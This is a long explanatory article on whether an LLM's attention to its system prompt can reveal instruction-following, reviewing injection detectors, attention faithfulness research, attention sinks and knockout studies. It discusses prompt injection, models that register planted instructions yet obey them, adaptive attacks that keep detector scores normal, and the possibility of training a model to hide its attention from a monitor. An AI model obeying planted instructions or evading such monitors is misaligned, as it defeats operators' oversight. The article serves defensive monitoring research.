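# Can attention to instructions show whether a language model is following them?

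## What is measured when a model "attends" to its instructions?

Attention is the mechanism that lets a large language model use one part of its input while it works on another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network built around attention, and nearly every current language model descends from that design. For each piece of text, a transformer computes weights over the text so far and mixes in information from each place in proportion to its weight. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record these weights.

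Companies deploy language models with standing instructions, such as to discuss only the company's products or never reveal customer records, and would like to know whether the model is following them before anything goes wrong. If the attention weight on the instructions were high when the model complies and low when it does not, an operator could monitor compliance by watching that weight. Researchers disagree about whether this works, partly because they mean several different things by both "attention to instructions" and "following instructions".

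### From a prompt to a set of weights

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation, and special markers added by the surrounding software. A typical prompt opens with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, followed by the user's text and often outside data such as a web page or an email. A person would see these parts as carrying different authority, but the model receives them as one sequence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) points out that the same layers process the whole sequence, with no hard boundary between instructions and data. This makes it possible for an attacker to plant an instruction in data that the model should only process, an attack called prompt injection.

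The sequence passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). At each layer, every token has a vector, a long list of numbers whose values the layers update by addition. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes layers that process information within a single position from attention layers, which move information between positions. Each attention layer contains many attention heads, which run in parallel.

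A head derives three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token $i$ up to and including the current one. The better the match, the more of that token's value $v_i$ goes into the result:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

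Here $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$, and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors (64 in the original transformer). Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. The left-hand formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Vaswani and colleagues write the same calculation for all tokens at once as $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})V$. Later tokens get a score of minus infinity, so their weight is zero.

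A head's attention weights sum to 1, so more weight on one token means less for the rest. The weights show which tokens the head reads from, but not what it copies from them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies.

### One head and four tokens

Suppose the system prompt is "Be brief" and the user's text is "Why". With a marker at the start, the model has four tokens: the marker, "Be", "brief" and "Why". Suppose one head at the last token gives them scaled scores of 1.79, 0, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials are about 6, 1, 2 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 10, gives attention weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Each token also has a value, which in a real model is a vector, but here let the values be the single numbers 0, 1, 5 and 2. The head's output is then 0.6×0 + 0.1×1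 + 0.2×5 + 0.1×2 = 1.3. The marker gets most of the weight but adds nothing to the output, a common pattern called an attention sink.

Instruction attention is the sum of the weights on the instruction tokens, here 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. For head $h$ in layer $l$ and a set of instruction tokens $I$:

$$A^{l,h}(I) = \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i^{l,h}$$

This is the definition that Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, used for a detector of prompt injections.

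### Choices that change the number

A language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and each computes new weights at every token. Any measure of the model's attention to its instructions therefore depends on which of those weights researchers choose to collect.

Researchers have to choose the token positions at which they measure attention. Hung and colleagues read the weights at the last token of the prompt, because the model produces the first token of the answer from that position. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for its own detector. This measurement is ready before the model has written anything, so an operator could still block the answer, but it covers only one position. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead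 record attention at every token the model generates. That could in principle show attention to a word limit declining halfway through an answer, but half the answer would already be written.

Studies also differ in which attention heads they average over. Hung and colleagues use a few selected heads (they call the result the focus score), Li and colleagues use all heads in all layers, and Qi and colleagues use the heads in the last four layers. Sometimes the model determines which heads can be used. Gupta and Tembey worked with a Qwen model that exposes full attention at only every fourth layer. To record the attention weights, they had to run a slower, unoptimised version of the attention software, because the optimised versions do not return the weights.

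Researchers must also choose which tokens to count as instruction tokens. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), a study of models that turn images and an instruction into actions, counts only the tokens that distinguish one instruction from the others possible in the same scene. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies instructions not to say a given word, measures the attention weight on "Do not" separately from the weight on the forbidden word. A plain sum would combine the two, even though attention to the forbidden word could conceivably make the model more likely to say it.

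The last choice is arithmetic. Applied to the single head in the example, four published formulas give four answers:

| Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over instruction tokens (Hung and colleagues) | 0.1 + 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Instruction share of the weight on instruction and data, ignoring markers (Qin and colleagues) | 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) | 0.75 |
| Average per instruction token (Li and colleagues) | 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 |
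| Instruction's share of the smallest set of tokens holding half the weight, divided by its share of the context (Qi and colleagues) | 0 ÷ 0.5 | 0 |

The zero arises because the marker alone holds more than half the weight. These scores are all legitimate, but length affects them differently. A long system prompt tends to have a larger sum because it has more tokens, while padding it with filler lowers the average. The score in the last row rises as the answer grows, even if the instruction's share of the high-weight tokens stays the same, because the instruction becomes a smaller share of the context.

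This matters when results seem to conflict. Li and colleagues associate failure with lower attention to constraints, while Qi and colleagues associate it with higher attention. But they use different formulas and define failure differently. Li and colleagues count a broken constraint as failure, and Qi and colleagues count a wrong answer to the underlying maths problem, so both findings may well be right.

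### Present, registered, obeyed

Instruction adherence concerns behaviour, specifically whether the output does what the instruction asked. Research on prompt injection often confuses it with injection presence, which is whether somebody planted a competing instruction in the input, and with recognition, which is whether something in the model's internal state registers that instruction as present or suspicious. Obedience to the planted instruction shows in the output, where that instruction overrides the one the model should have followed.

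Models often resist planted instructions, so the presence of one doesn't show whether the model followed it. Qin and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 500 inputs with planted instructions during a sentiment classification task. The model resisted 322 of them under the barest version of the operator's instructions and all 500 under each of the two most heavily reinforced versions, though the planted instructions were present under every version.

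A model that recognises a planted instruction does not always resist it either. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input, to tell whether the model had just received a planted instruction. Gupta and Tembey cite their finding that in 47.0 per cent of the 634 turns where a planted instruction was present and the probe flagged it, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Dong and colleagues call this the knowledge–action gap.

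Obedience is also the hardest of these to label. Researchers know whether an instruction is present because they built the dataset, but they have to judge from the answer whether the model obeyed it. A model that quotes, translates or warns about a planted instruction has not obeyed it. Gupta and Tembey had a language model judge each response twice, and 645 of 4,000 baseline cases needed a further judgement.

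Most failures to follow instructions involve no attacker. A model runs over a word limit, for example, or puts commas in a text that should have none. Li and colleagues studied failures of this kind and found that asking models to reason step by step often made them more common. On one benchmark, the share of constraints that Llama-3-8B satisfied fell from 75.2 to 59.0 per cent. Because these cases contain no planted text, a measure that detects attention moving towards an attacker's text might miss them.

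### Scoring a gauge

Suppose a detector flags a run as a likely override when instruction attention falls below a threshold. Instruction attention was 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 in three runs where an override happened, and 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 in four runs where the model complied. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector catches two of the three overrides and flags no compliant runs. Its false-negative rate, the share of overrides it misses, is one third, and its false-positive rate, the share of compliant runs it flags, is zero. With a threshold of 0.48, it catches every override but also flags one of the four compliant runs, so its false-negative rate is zero and its false-positive rate is 25 per cent.

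AUROC summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a score more indicative of an override than a random negative case does. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of a positive and a negative case. The override has the lower attention in 11 of them (in the exception, it has 0.45 against 0.30), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

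The choice of heads can change the AUROC considerably. On a public set of prompt injections, Hung and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.821 from Llama 3 when they used every head. Keeping only the 0.3 per cent of heads that best separated normal from attacked text in a small calibration set raised it to 0.986, but keeping only 0.1 per cent gave 0.869. The formula can matter much less. Qin and colleagues tried six ways of combining the weight on instructions with the weight on data, and the AUROC for predicting obedience stayed between 0.947 and 0.953. However, unlike a plain average, their classifier learned a separate coefficient for each head.

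Interpreting an AUROC or an error rate requires knowing which inputs counted as positive and which as negative. Hung and colleagues' positives include attacks that the model may have ignored, so their figures measure how well a detector identifies the presence of an injection. Qin and colleagues therefore add a second false-positive rate, FPR-S, which they compute only on inputs that contain a planted instruction the model would resist. Of the 500 attacks above, 322 were harmless in practice. A detector that flagged all 500 and no clean inputs would have an ordinary false-positive rate of zero but an FPR-S of 100 per cent.

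### Four claims in one phrase

"Attention tracks compliance" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that instruction attention correlates positively with compliance across a set of runs. A researcher can show this with only the attention weights and an accurate label for each outcome. *Beyond Linear Decodability* reports such a correlation from 48 observations, each pairing a model with an instruction in a grasping task.

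To test prediction on new inputs, the researcher has to fix the heads, formula and threshold first and then try them on fresh cases, because with so many heads to choose from, a few will separate any small sample by luck. The fresh cases should differ from the earlier ones in important ways. Dong and colleagues ran a demanding test of this kind, though their probes use hidden states (the token vectors themselves) and not attention. They trained on 8 attack settings and tested on 16 in which the agent's instructions, the type of attack and the family of tasks were all new.

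Only an intervention can establish causation, meaning that the model complies because it attends to the instructions. The researcher changes the attention, leaves the prompt alone and checks whether the behaviour changes. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such intervention, which boosts attention to instruction tokens, while *Beyond Linear Decodability* states that it did not test an attention-only intervention. A successful boost shows that extra attention can produce compliance, but not that a particular failure happened for lack of attention.

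A detector can work even if what it measures does not cause the behavior it detects. But people write prompts to fool detectors, and a detector is robust only if the link between its score and the model's behavior holds when someone is trying to break it. Testing this requires an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the detector, that makes the model obey the planted instruction while keeping the detector's score looking normal. Qin and colleagues ran a test of this sort by giving the attacker access to their detector's scores. A high AUROC on attacks designed without knowledge of the detector does not test robustness.

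## Does a large attention weight show what drove the output?

An operator who sees a high attention weight on the system prompt may conclude that the prompt shaped the answer. Researchers used to interpret attention in much smaller models the same way. They would train a network to classify film reviews, colour each word by its attention weight, and present the words with the highest weights as the reason for the classification. In 2019, three papers tested whether those words really were the reason.

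The disagreement was partly over what an explanation has to be. A faithful explanation reports what produced the output, while a plausible one only has to make sense to a reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that mattered. It also treats measuring faithfulness as an unsolved problem, so none of the tests below is conclusive.

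### Three papers from 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of those vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights faithfully explain the prediction, heavily weighted words should also rank as important on other measures, and moving the weight to other words should change the prediction.

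The other measures were gradients (how fast the output changes as a word's input changes) and leave-one-out (how much deleting the word changes the output). Kendall's τ was used to compare each measure's ranking of the words with attention's. It is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 when they agree on only half. On film reviews from IMDb, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, meaning the two put about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order. On posts about baseball and hockey, it was only about 0.1. Leave-one-out gave similar numbers. With a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

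Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights mattered to a trained network's prediction by replacing them and keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the prediction very little. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. For one negative review, the original weights favoured the word "waste", but the network gave the same score of 0.01 with weights that favoured "was". The search succeeded for many texts. The main exception was medical records that the network classified as showing diabetes. Those classifications probably depend on a few telltale words, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

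Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the weight on the most heavily attended item to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier chose a different category. Across four datasets, the category changed only about 9 to 14 per cent of the time, even though these models typically spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences. One likely reason is redundancy, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Still, zeroing the top item's weight nearly always had a larger effect than zeroing that of an item picked at random, so the weights were not arbitrary.

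They also removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually did better than a random order but worse than ranking by gradient. In every model where an earlier layer had mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator", a milder verdict than Jain and Wallace's.

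Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters trained jointly with the layers that take those weights as input. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights directly, separately for each text, and had not shown that any trained network would produce the replacements. An average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output, which makes its success unsurprising.

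Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that Jain and Wallace set too strict a standard. They wrote that attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation". If a review calls a film both dull and badly acted, a network could classify the review as negative from either remark. Pointing to "dull" is then a reasonable explanation, even though "badly acted" would have led to the same output. A second set of attention weights that gives the same result counts against the first only if the explanation has to be unique.

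In their own experiments, they first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. They trained networks with equal attention weights on every word and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, but on news articles it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Altering attention is unlikely to have much effect on tasks that barely need it, so they dropped the two news datasets.

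They then trained whole networks to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This is a fairer test, because one set of parameters has to produce the unusual weights for every text. On the IMDb reviews, one of these networks scored 0.906 against the original's 0.902, while its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. On most datasets, though, the trained networks could not shift attention nearly as far as the hand-set weights had without changing the predictions.

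Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple network that sees every word in isolation. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help it. These are its F1 scores (SST is a set of short sentences from film reviews):

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
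| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide on three datasets and practically tied on the fourth. On both sets of film reviews, the adversary's weights were worse than no guidance. Ordinary training therefore seems to put weight on words that matter, even though researchers can train a network that behaves the same but attends to other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that this possibility should worry anyone who wants attention to give one true, faithful account of the output.

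Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, were less sure what the adversaries showed. An adversary has to copy the original model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which probably pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and therefore similar attention. If they are right, the experiment understates how freely attention can vary.

### What changes in a language model

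Tutek and Šnajder also explained why attention weights are hard to interpret in recurrent classifiers. Before the vector for "waste" reaches the attention layer, the recurrent network has mixed in the rest of the review, and its training doesn't reward preserving the word itself. They proposed adding the word's original vector back in, or training the network to predict hidden words as well as to classify. Language models have something close to both, because they learn by predicting words and each layer adds to a token's vector without replacing it. Some of the problems found in 2019 may therefore be less serious in language models.

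Other problems are worse in large language models. The 2019 classifiers had one set of attention weights per text, or two when they attended to words and then to sentences. Llama 3.1 has a set for each head, with 1,024 heads in the 8-billion-parameter version and 16,128 in the 405-billion-parameter version (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). Each layer also adds its output to what is already there (the residual path), so information that a token took from the instruction in layer 3 may still be present in layer 30, where the token's attention weight on the instruction could be zero.

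Information can arrive indirectly too. Suppose the last token gives the instruction a weight of 0.1 and gives 0.5 to a word in the user's text, and that this word had itself given the instruction 0.6 in the layer below. The indirect route has a combined weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, three times the direct one, but a detector reading the last token would record only 0.1. The word in the middle is a relay token. Barbero and colleagues derive a bound that adds up all such routes through $L$ layers:

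$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \, \bar\alpha^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1},k_{L-2}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

The left side measures how strongly token $j$'s final vector responds to a small change in token $i$'s initial vector. $C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight for one step, summed over heads, with an extra term for steps that stay at the same token. This is only an upper limit, and it ignores the effect of the change on the attention weights themselves, but it shows that a single layer's weights capture few of the paths by which one token can affect another.

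Following attention through the layers seems to help. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method by Abnar and Zuidema that treats attention as a flow through the whole network. Its results agree better with deletion and gradient measures than raw attention weights do. Knockout experiments, which block chosen routes, test more directly what drove the output.

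### Recent tests on language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, ran a test derived from the erasure test on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest attention, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the model's original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the attention-based selection beats, so 50 per cent is no better than chance.

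On film reviews alone, attention's win rate ranged from 44.0 per cent for GPT-2 to 94.9 per cent for a Qwen model. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, attention's win rate was below 50 per cent in 4, while that of gradients was below 50 per cent in 14. In the older debate, Jain and Wallace had treated disagreement with gradients as evidence against attention, but gradients were the less reliable of the two in this test.

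The result also depended on whether the removed tokens were replaced. For Llama 3.2, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, attention won 86.4 per cent of the time when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, but 42.6 per cent when they replaced them with tokens from other examples. For Qwen on the same task, both ways of removing tokens gave about 77 per cent. There is therefore no general answer to whether attention is faithful, even for a single model, and a result from one task is weak evidence of how the model reads a system prompt.

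Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested causation by adding a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four small models. This raised the average attention on those tokens by 16 to 24 per cent. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model predicted text no better, the larger Llama model possibly got worse, and the effects on OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. Other experiments in the paper suggest that these tokens do matter, and Dangal and Shakya conclude that the tokens contribute through what their vectors contain, not through how much attention they get.

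This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the extra attention only between tokens five places apart, but looked for its effects at distances of 40 to 90. They also pushed every head in the same direction, which may have helped some and harmed others. Their result also concerns punctuation, so it may not apply to instructions.

A transformer trained on a number-theory problem provides a clearer example of a mismatch between attention and effect. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) measured how much each input position affected the output by altering the model's internal values there. The position for the prime 31 had the largest effect, although its attention weight in the head shown was below 0.01. The position for 11 was one of the two most heavily attended but was not among the ten with the largest effect. The attention weights correctly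 indicated that primes mattered more than other numbers, but not which primes mattered most.

### Weight is not contribution

Such mismatches arise partly because a head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes almost nothing to the output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of each product, $\|\alpha_j f(x_j)\|$, instead of the weight $\alpha_j$ alone, where $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector after the head's final transformation.

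They applied this to BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives a great deal of attention to the marker between two passages, but that changing this attention hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's transformed vectors tend to be short where its attention weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancel. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Raw attention weights are therefore most misleading about markers and, to a lesser degree, punctuation. They can also mislead about ordinary words, because rarer words tended to have longer vectors and so contributed more for the same weight.

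Suppose a head divides its attention between the first token, an instruction and some data, and that the value vectors have the sizes shown:

| | Attention weight | Value size | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 8% |
| Instruction | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 46% |
| Data | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 46% |

The first token has by far the largest attention weight but contributes very little. The data gets twice as much attention as the instruction, yet their contributions are equal in size. These sizes don't show the direction of each contribution or its later effect. Two vectors of length 0.20 may point in similar or opposite directions, and later layers may or may not use what they add.

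### The first token and other sinks

The large weight on the first token in this example is typical. Barbero and colleagues found that in an ordinary prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80 per cent of all attention goes to the marker that opens the text. They also found that 46 per cent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model give this marker an average weight of at least 0.8, compared with 73 per cent in the 70-billion one and 78 per cent in the 405-billion one.

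This can badly distort instruction attention, because the system prompt usually comes first and an operator may well count the opening token as part of it. In the example above, instruction attention would then be 0.80 instead of 0.10. If the head moved 0.20 of its weight from the first token to the data, the score would drop to 0.60, even though the words of the instruction would still get 0.10. A measure based on contributions is distorted much less, because including the first token raises the instruction's figure only from 0.20 to 0.235.

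Sinks exist partly because attention weights have to sum to 1. Even when no token is relevant to a head, its weight has to go somewhere, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the first token as the default place because it is always there. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker. The marker has the shortest value vector, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output. They argue that this keeps deep models from blending their tokens together. When they removed the marker from Gemma's prompt, changing a single word altered the other tokens' vectors much more.

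The first token's meaning seems to have little to do with the large weight it receives. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks persist in sequences of random tokens, and that in Llama-2-7B the weight on the first token jumps at around the second layer. Some researchers do think that sinks carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, cites an analysis in which the sink holds global information that shapes the output. But the first token cannot hold information about the instruction that follows, because a token in these models can only attend to itself and earlier tokens. This is a strong reason to leave the first token out when summing attention to the instruction.

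Leaving out the opening marker may not remove every attention sink. Barbero and colleagues trained small models without a fixed opening marker, and a sink formed on whatever token came first. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes further sinks that, in some models, arise only in the middle layers, at positions such as tokens 1,120 and 2,768. One of these could fall inside a long system prompt or a retrieved document.

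Researchers run into this problem when they measure attention. Dangal and Shakya were tracking how attention declines with distance, but in one Llama model, attention at exactly 100 tokens was more than three and a half times its value at five tokens. Their sampling had landed on the first token, so they had to discard that distance. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor for prompt injection, averages attention over heads and layers. It has to account for sink tokens that receive disproportionate weight and for words of a malicious instruction that receive very little.

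The size of the distortion depends on the model's design. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a learned gate after the attention step, so that a head can contribute little without putting its weight on a sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the best version cut attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent in a 15-billion-parameter model. An alarm threshold set on an ungated model would probably be useless on a gated one, even if both followed instructions equally well.

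### A weight has no sign

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a token pushed the model towards its output or away from it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the input with the largest attention weight works against the model's prediction. The test removes that input and checks the model's confidence in its original prediction. Confidence should fall if the input supported the prediction, so a rise counts as a violation.

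Raw attention failed this test in 31 per cent of cases on restaurant and business reviews, 28 per cent on news articles and 40 per cent on questions about images, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be positive or negative, reduced the failures to between 2 and 6 per cent. Multiplying by the size of the value vector did not help much, because sizes, like attention weights, are never negative. Failures also tended to become more common as Liu and colleagues added layers, so the problem may be worse in language models with dozens of layers. Some of the failures may be artefacts, because removing an input can itself confuse a model, although Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing inputs.

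The sign matters especially for instructions not to say something, because attention to the forbidden word could help the model avoid it or make a slip more likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* studied cases where the model was strongly inclined to say a forbidden word. The average attention weight on that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model said it and 0.012 when it did not, and the average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. At least when averaged over heads, attention to the instruction did not show whether the model followed it.

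### What this means for a monitor

A monitor needs a score that differs reliably between compliance and override, even if the score doesn't explain the answer. None of the 2019 papers tested whether attention provides such a score. Their results do show that an operator cannot treat high attention to the instructions as proof that the system prompt caused a particular answer, or blame a failure on low attention without further evidence.

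Jain and Wallace's altered weights are a bigger problem for explaining a model's output than for monitoring the model. A monitor reads the weights that the model actually computes, and an unmodified model may never compute the ones their search found. The trained adversaries are more troubling for a monitor because they show that models can behave similarly with very different attention, and somebody could deliberately train a language model to hide its attention. Even without that, a new version of the model might follow instructions just as well but attend differently, so the monitor would need recalibrating after each update.

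Attention weights can also help predict a token's influence, although simply averaging them over heads is unreliable. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) trained a predictor to estimate how much each earlier token influenced a passage that a language model had written. They gave it each head's attention weight as a separate input and trained it on the effects of removing tokens. It performed about as well as methods that remove tokens many times for every passage, with much less computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) takes a similar approach to images, using 1,152 attention features for each pair of a text passage and an image region in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads.

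A learned predictor can ignore heads whose attention goes mostly to a sink, and it can give a negative coefficient to a head whose attention tends to accompany failure. This avoids some problems with raw weights, and no single weight has to be a faithful explanation. However, these two methods predict influence, and an instruction can influence an answer without the model obeying it. To predict compliance, researchers have to train and test on outputs checked for compliance.

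## What happens when the model is stopped from reading the instruction?

In an attention knockout, researchers block a model's attention to its instructions and see whether the output changes. This tests whether the model complies because of that attention. In *Instruction Anchor* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues credit the method to a 2023 paper by Geva, Bastings and colleagues on how language models recall facts.

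Knockouts have shown that attention can overstate or understate a token's influence. A model may attend heavily to a token that no longer has much effect on the output. It may also follow an instruction that it barely attends to when answering, because it has already copied the instruction's content into its representations of the tokens in between and reads it from there.

### How to block attention

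Researchers block a connection between two tokens by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. The connection's attention weight becomes zero, and the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to 1. Researchers choose which tokens can't attend to which others, and in which layers and heads. Then they run the model with and without the block and compare its answers, or the probabilities it gives them.

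Blocking attention to the instruction also increases the weight on the rest of the text. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.2 to the instruction, 0.5 to the user's text and 0.3 to a document. Without the instruction, the other two weights become 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. If the output changes, the reason could be the missing instruction or the extra influence of the document. The increase is larger when more weight is removed. If an opening marker holds 0.8 of the weight, blocking it along with the system prompt would make every other weight at least five times as large. Setting the instruction's weight to zero after the softmax would leave the others at 0.5 and 0.3, but they would then sum to only 0.8, while in normal use the weights always sum to 1.

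Blocking attention can have large side effects. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. On one set of tasks, it normally succeeded 93.5 per cent of the time. When they blocked attention between image and text tokens while the model processed its input, success fell to zero. When they also stopped the tokens that produce the robot's actions from reading the text, success rose to 71.5 per cent. Taking away more information should not help, so the first block probably did harm beyond removing information.

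Good knockout studies therefore need controls. The simplest is to block a different stretch of text of the same length, which should have little effect if the model depends on the instruction. Ideally this text would also receive about as much attention as the instruction, because blocking text with almost no attention weight has almost no side effect. A study that targets only certain heads needs one control for the choice of tokens and another for the choice of heads. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) tests the tokens by blocking the same heads from reading irrelevant ones, and Zhang and colleagues test the heads by switching off the same number at random.

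Tokens close to the answer may affect it merely because they are close. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues compared the words that told the model what to do with nearby words that only set the format of the answer. They also tested the model on unrelated tasks to make sure they hadn't simply broken it. If researchers test only cases the model got wrong, almost any disturbance will fix a few, so they should also report how many correct answers the block makes wrong.

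### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis splits an input's effect by the route it takes through the model. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought this method from statistics to language models in 2020. They studied gender bias by changing a word such as "nurse" to "man" and measuring how much of the resulting change in the model's pronoun choice went through particular neurons and attention heads.

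Suppose a system prompt says "Reply in French." and a researcher wants to know how much of its effect goes through the full stop at the end. The model replies in French with probability 0.9 with the instruction and 0.1 with neutral text instead, so the total effect is 0.8. The researcher then runs the neutral prompt again, but replaces the vectors at its full stop with those saved from the French run. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the indirect effect (the part that goes through the full stop) is 0.3. To measure the direct effect, the researcher runs the French prompt, but replaces the vectors at its full stop with those from the neutral run. If the probability is then 0.5, the direct effect is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The two add up to 0.7 rather than 0.8 because some of the effect arises only when the instruction acts through both routes at once.

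Activation patching replaces a model's internal vectors with ones saved from another run. It can show that a stored vector is enough to produce a behaviour, while a knockout shows whether the model needs a particular route. If two routes can each produce the behaviour, it may continue when only one of them is blocked.

*CASE* (2026) proves that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, blocking attention from the answer tokens to the instruction, in every layer and head, removes only the direct path. The instruction can still influence the answer through the reasoning text and earlier answer tokens, which limits what this knockout can establish.

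### A token with high attention and little effect

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, compared attention with causal importance for a single token in text-only models. They optimised an artificial input token until Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce a passage averaging about 1,440 tokens from it word for word. This token attracted 20 to 60 per cent of the attention in some layers. When they put such a token in front of questions about how a short text continues, accuracy fell from 61.9 to 40.8 per cent, even though the original text was still in the prompt.

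Tarasov and colleagues tested whether the high attention to the token caused the harm. They blocked attention to it one layer at a time, then in a growing set of layers from the first upwards, and finally in a growing set from the last downwards. Blocking it in only the first several layers brought accuracy back to normal. Working down from the last layer made little difference until the set included the early layers. The token received the most attention in late layers, but blocking it in any one of those had almost no effect on accuracy or on the model's ability to reproduce the passage. They found the same pattern in two smaller models.

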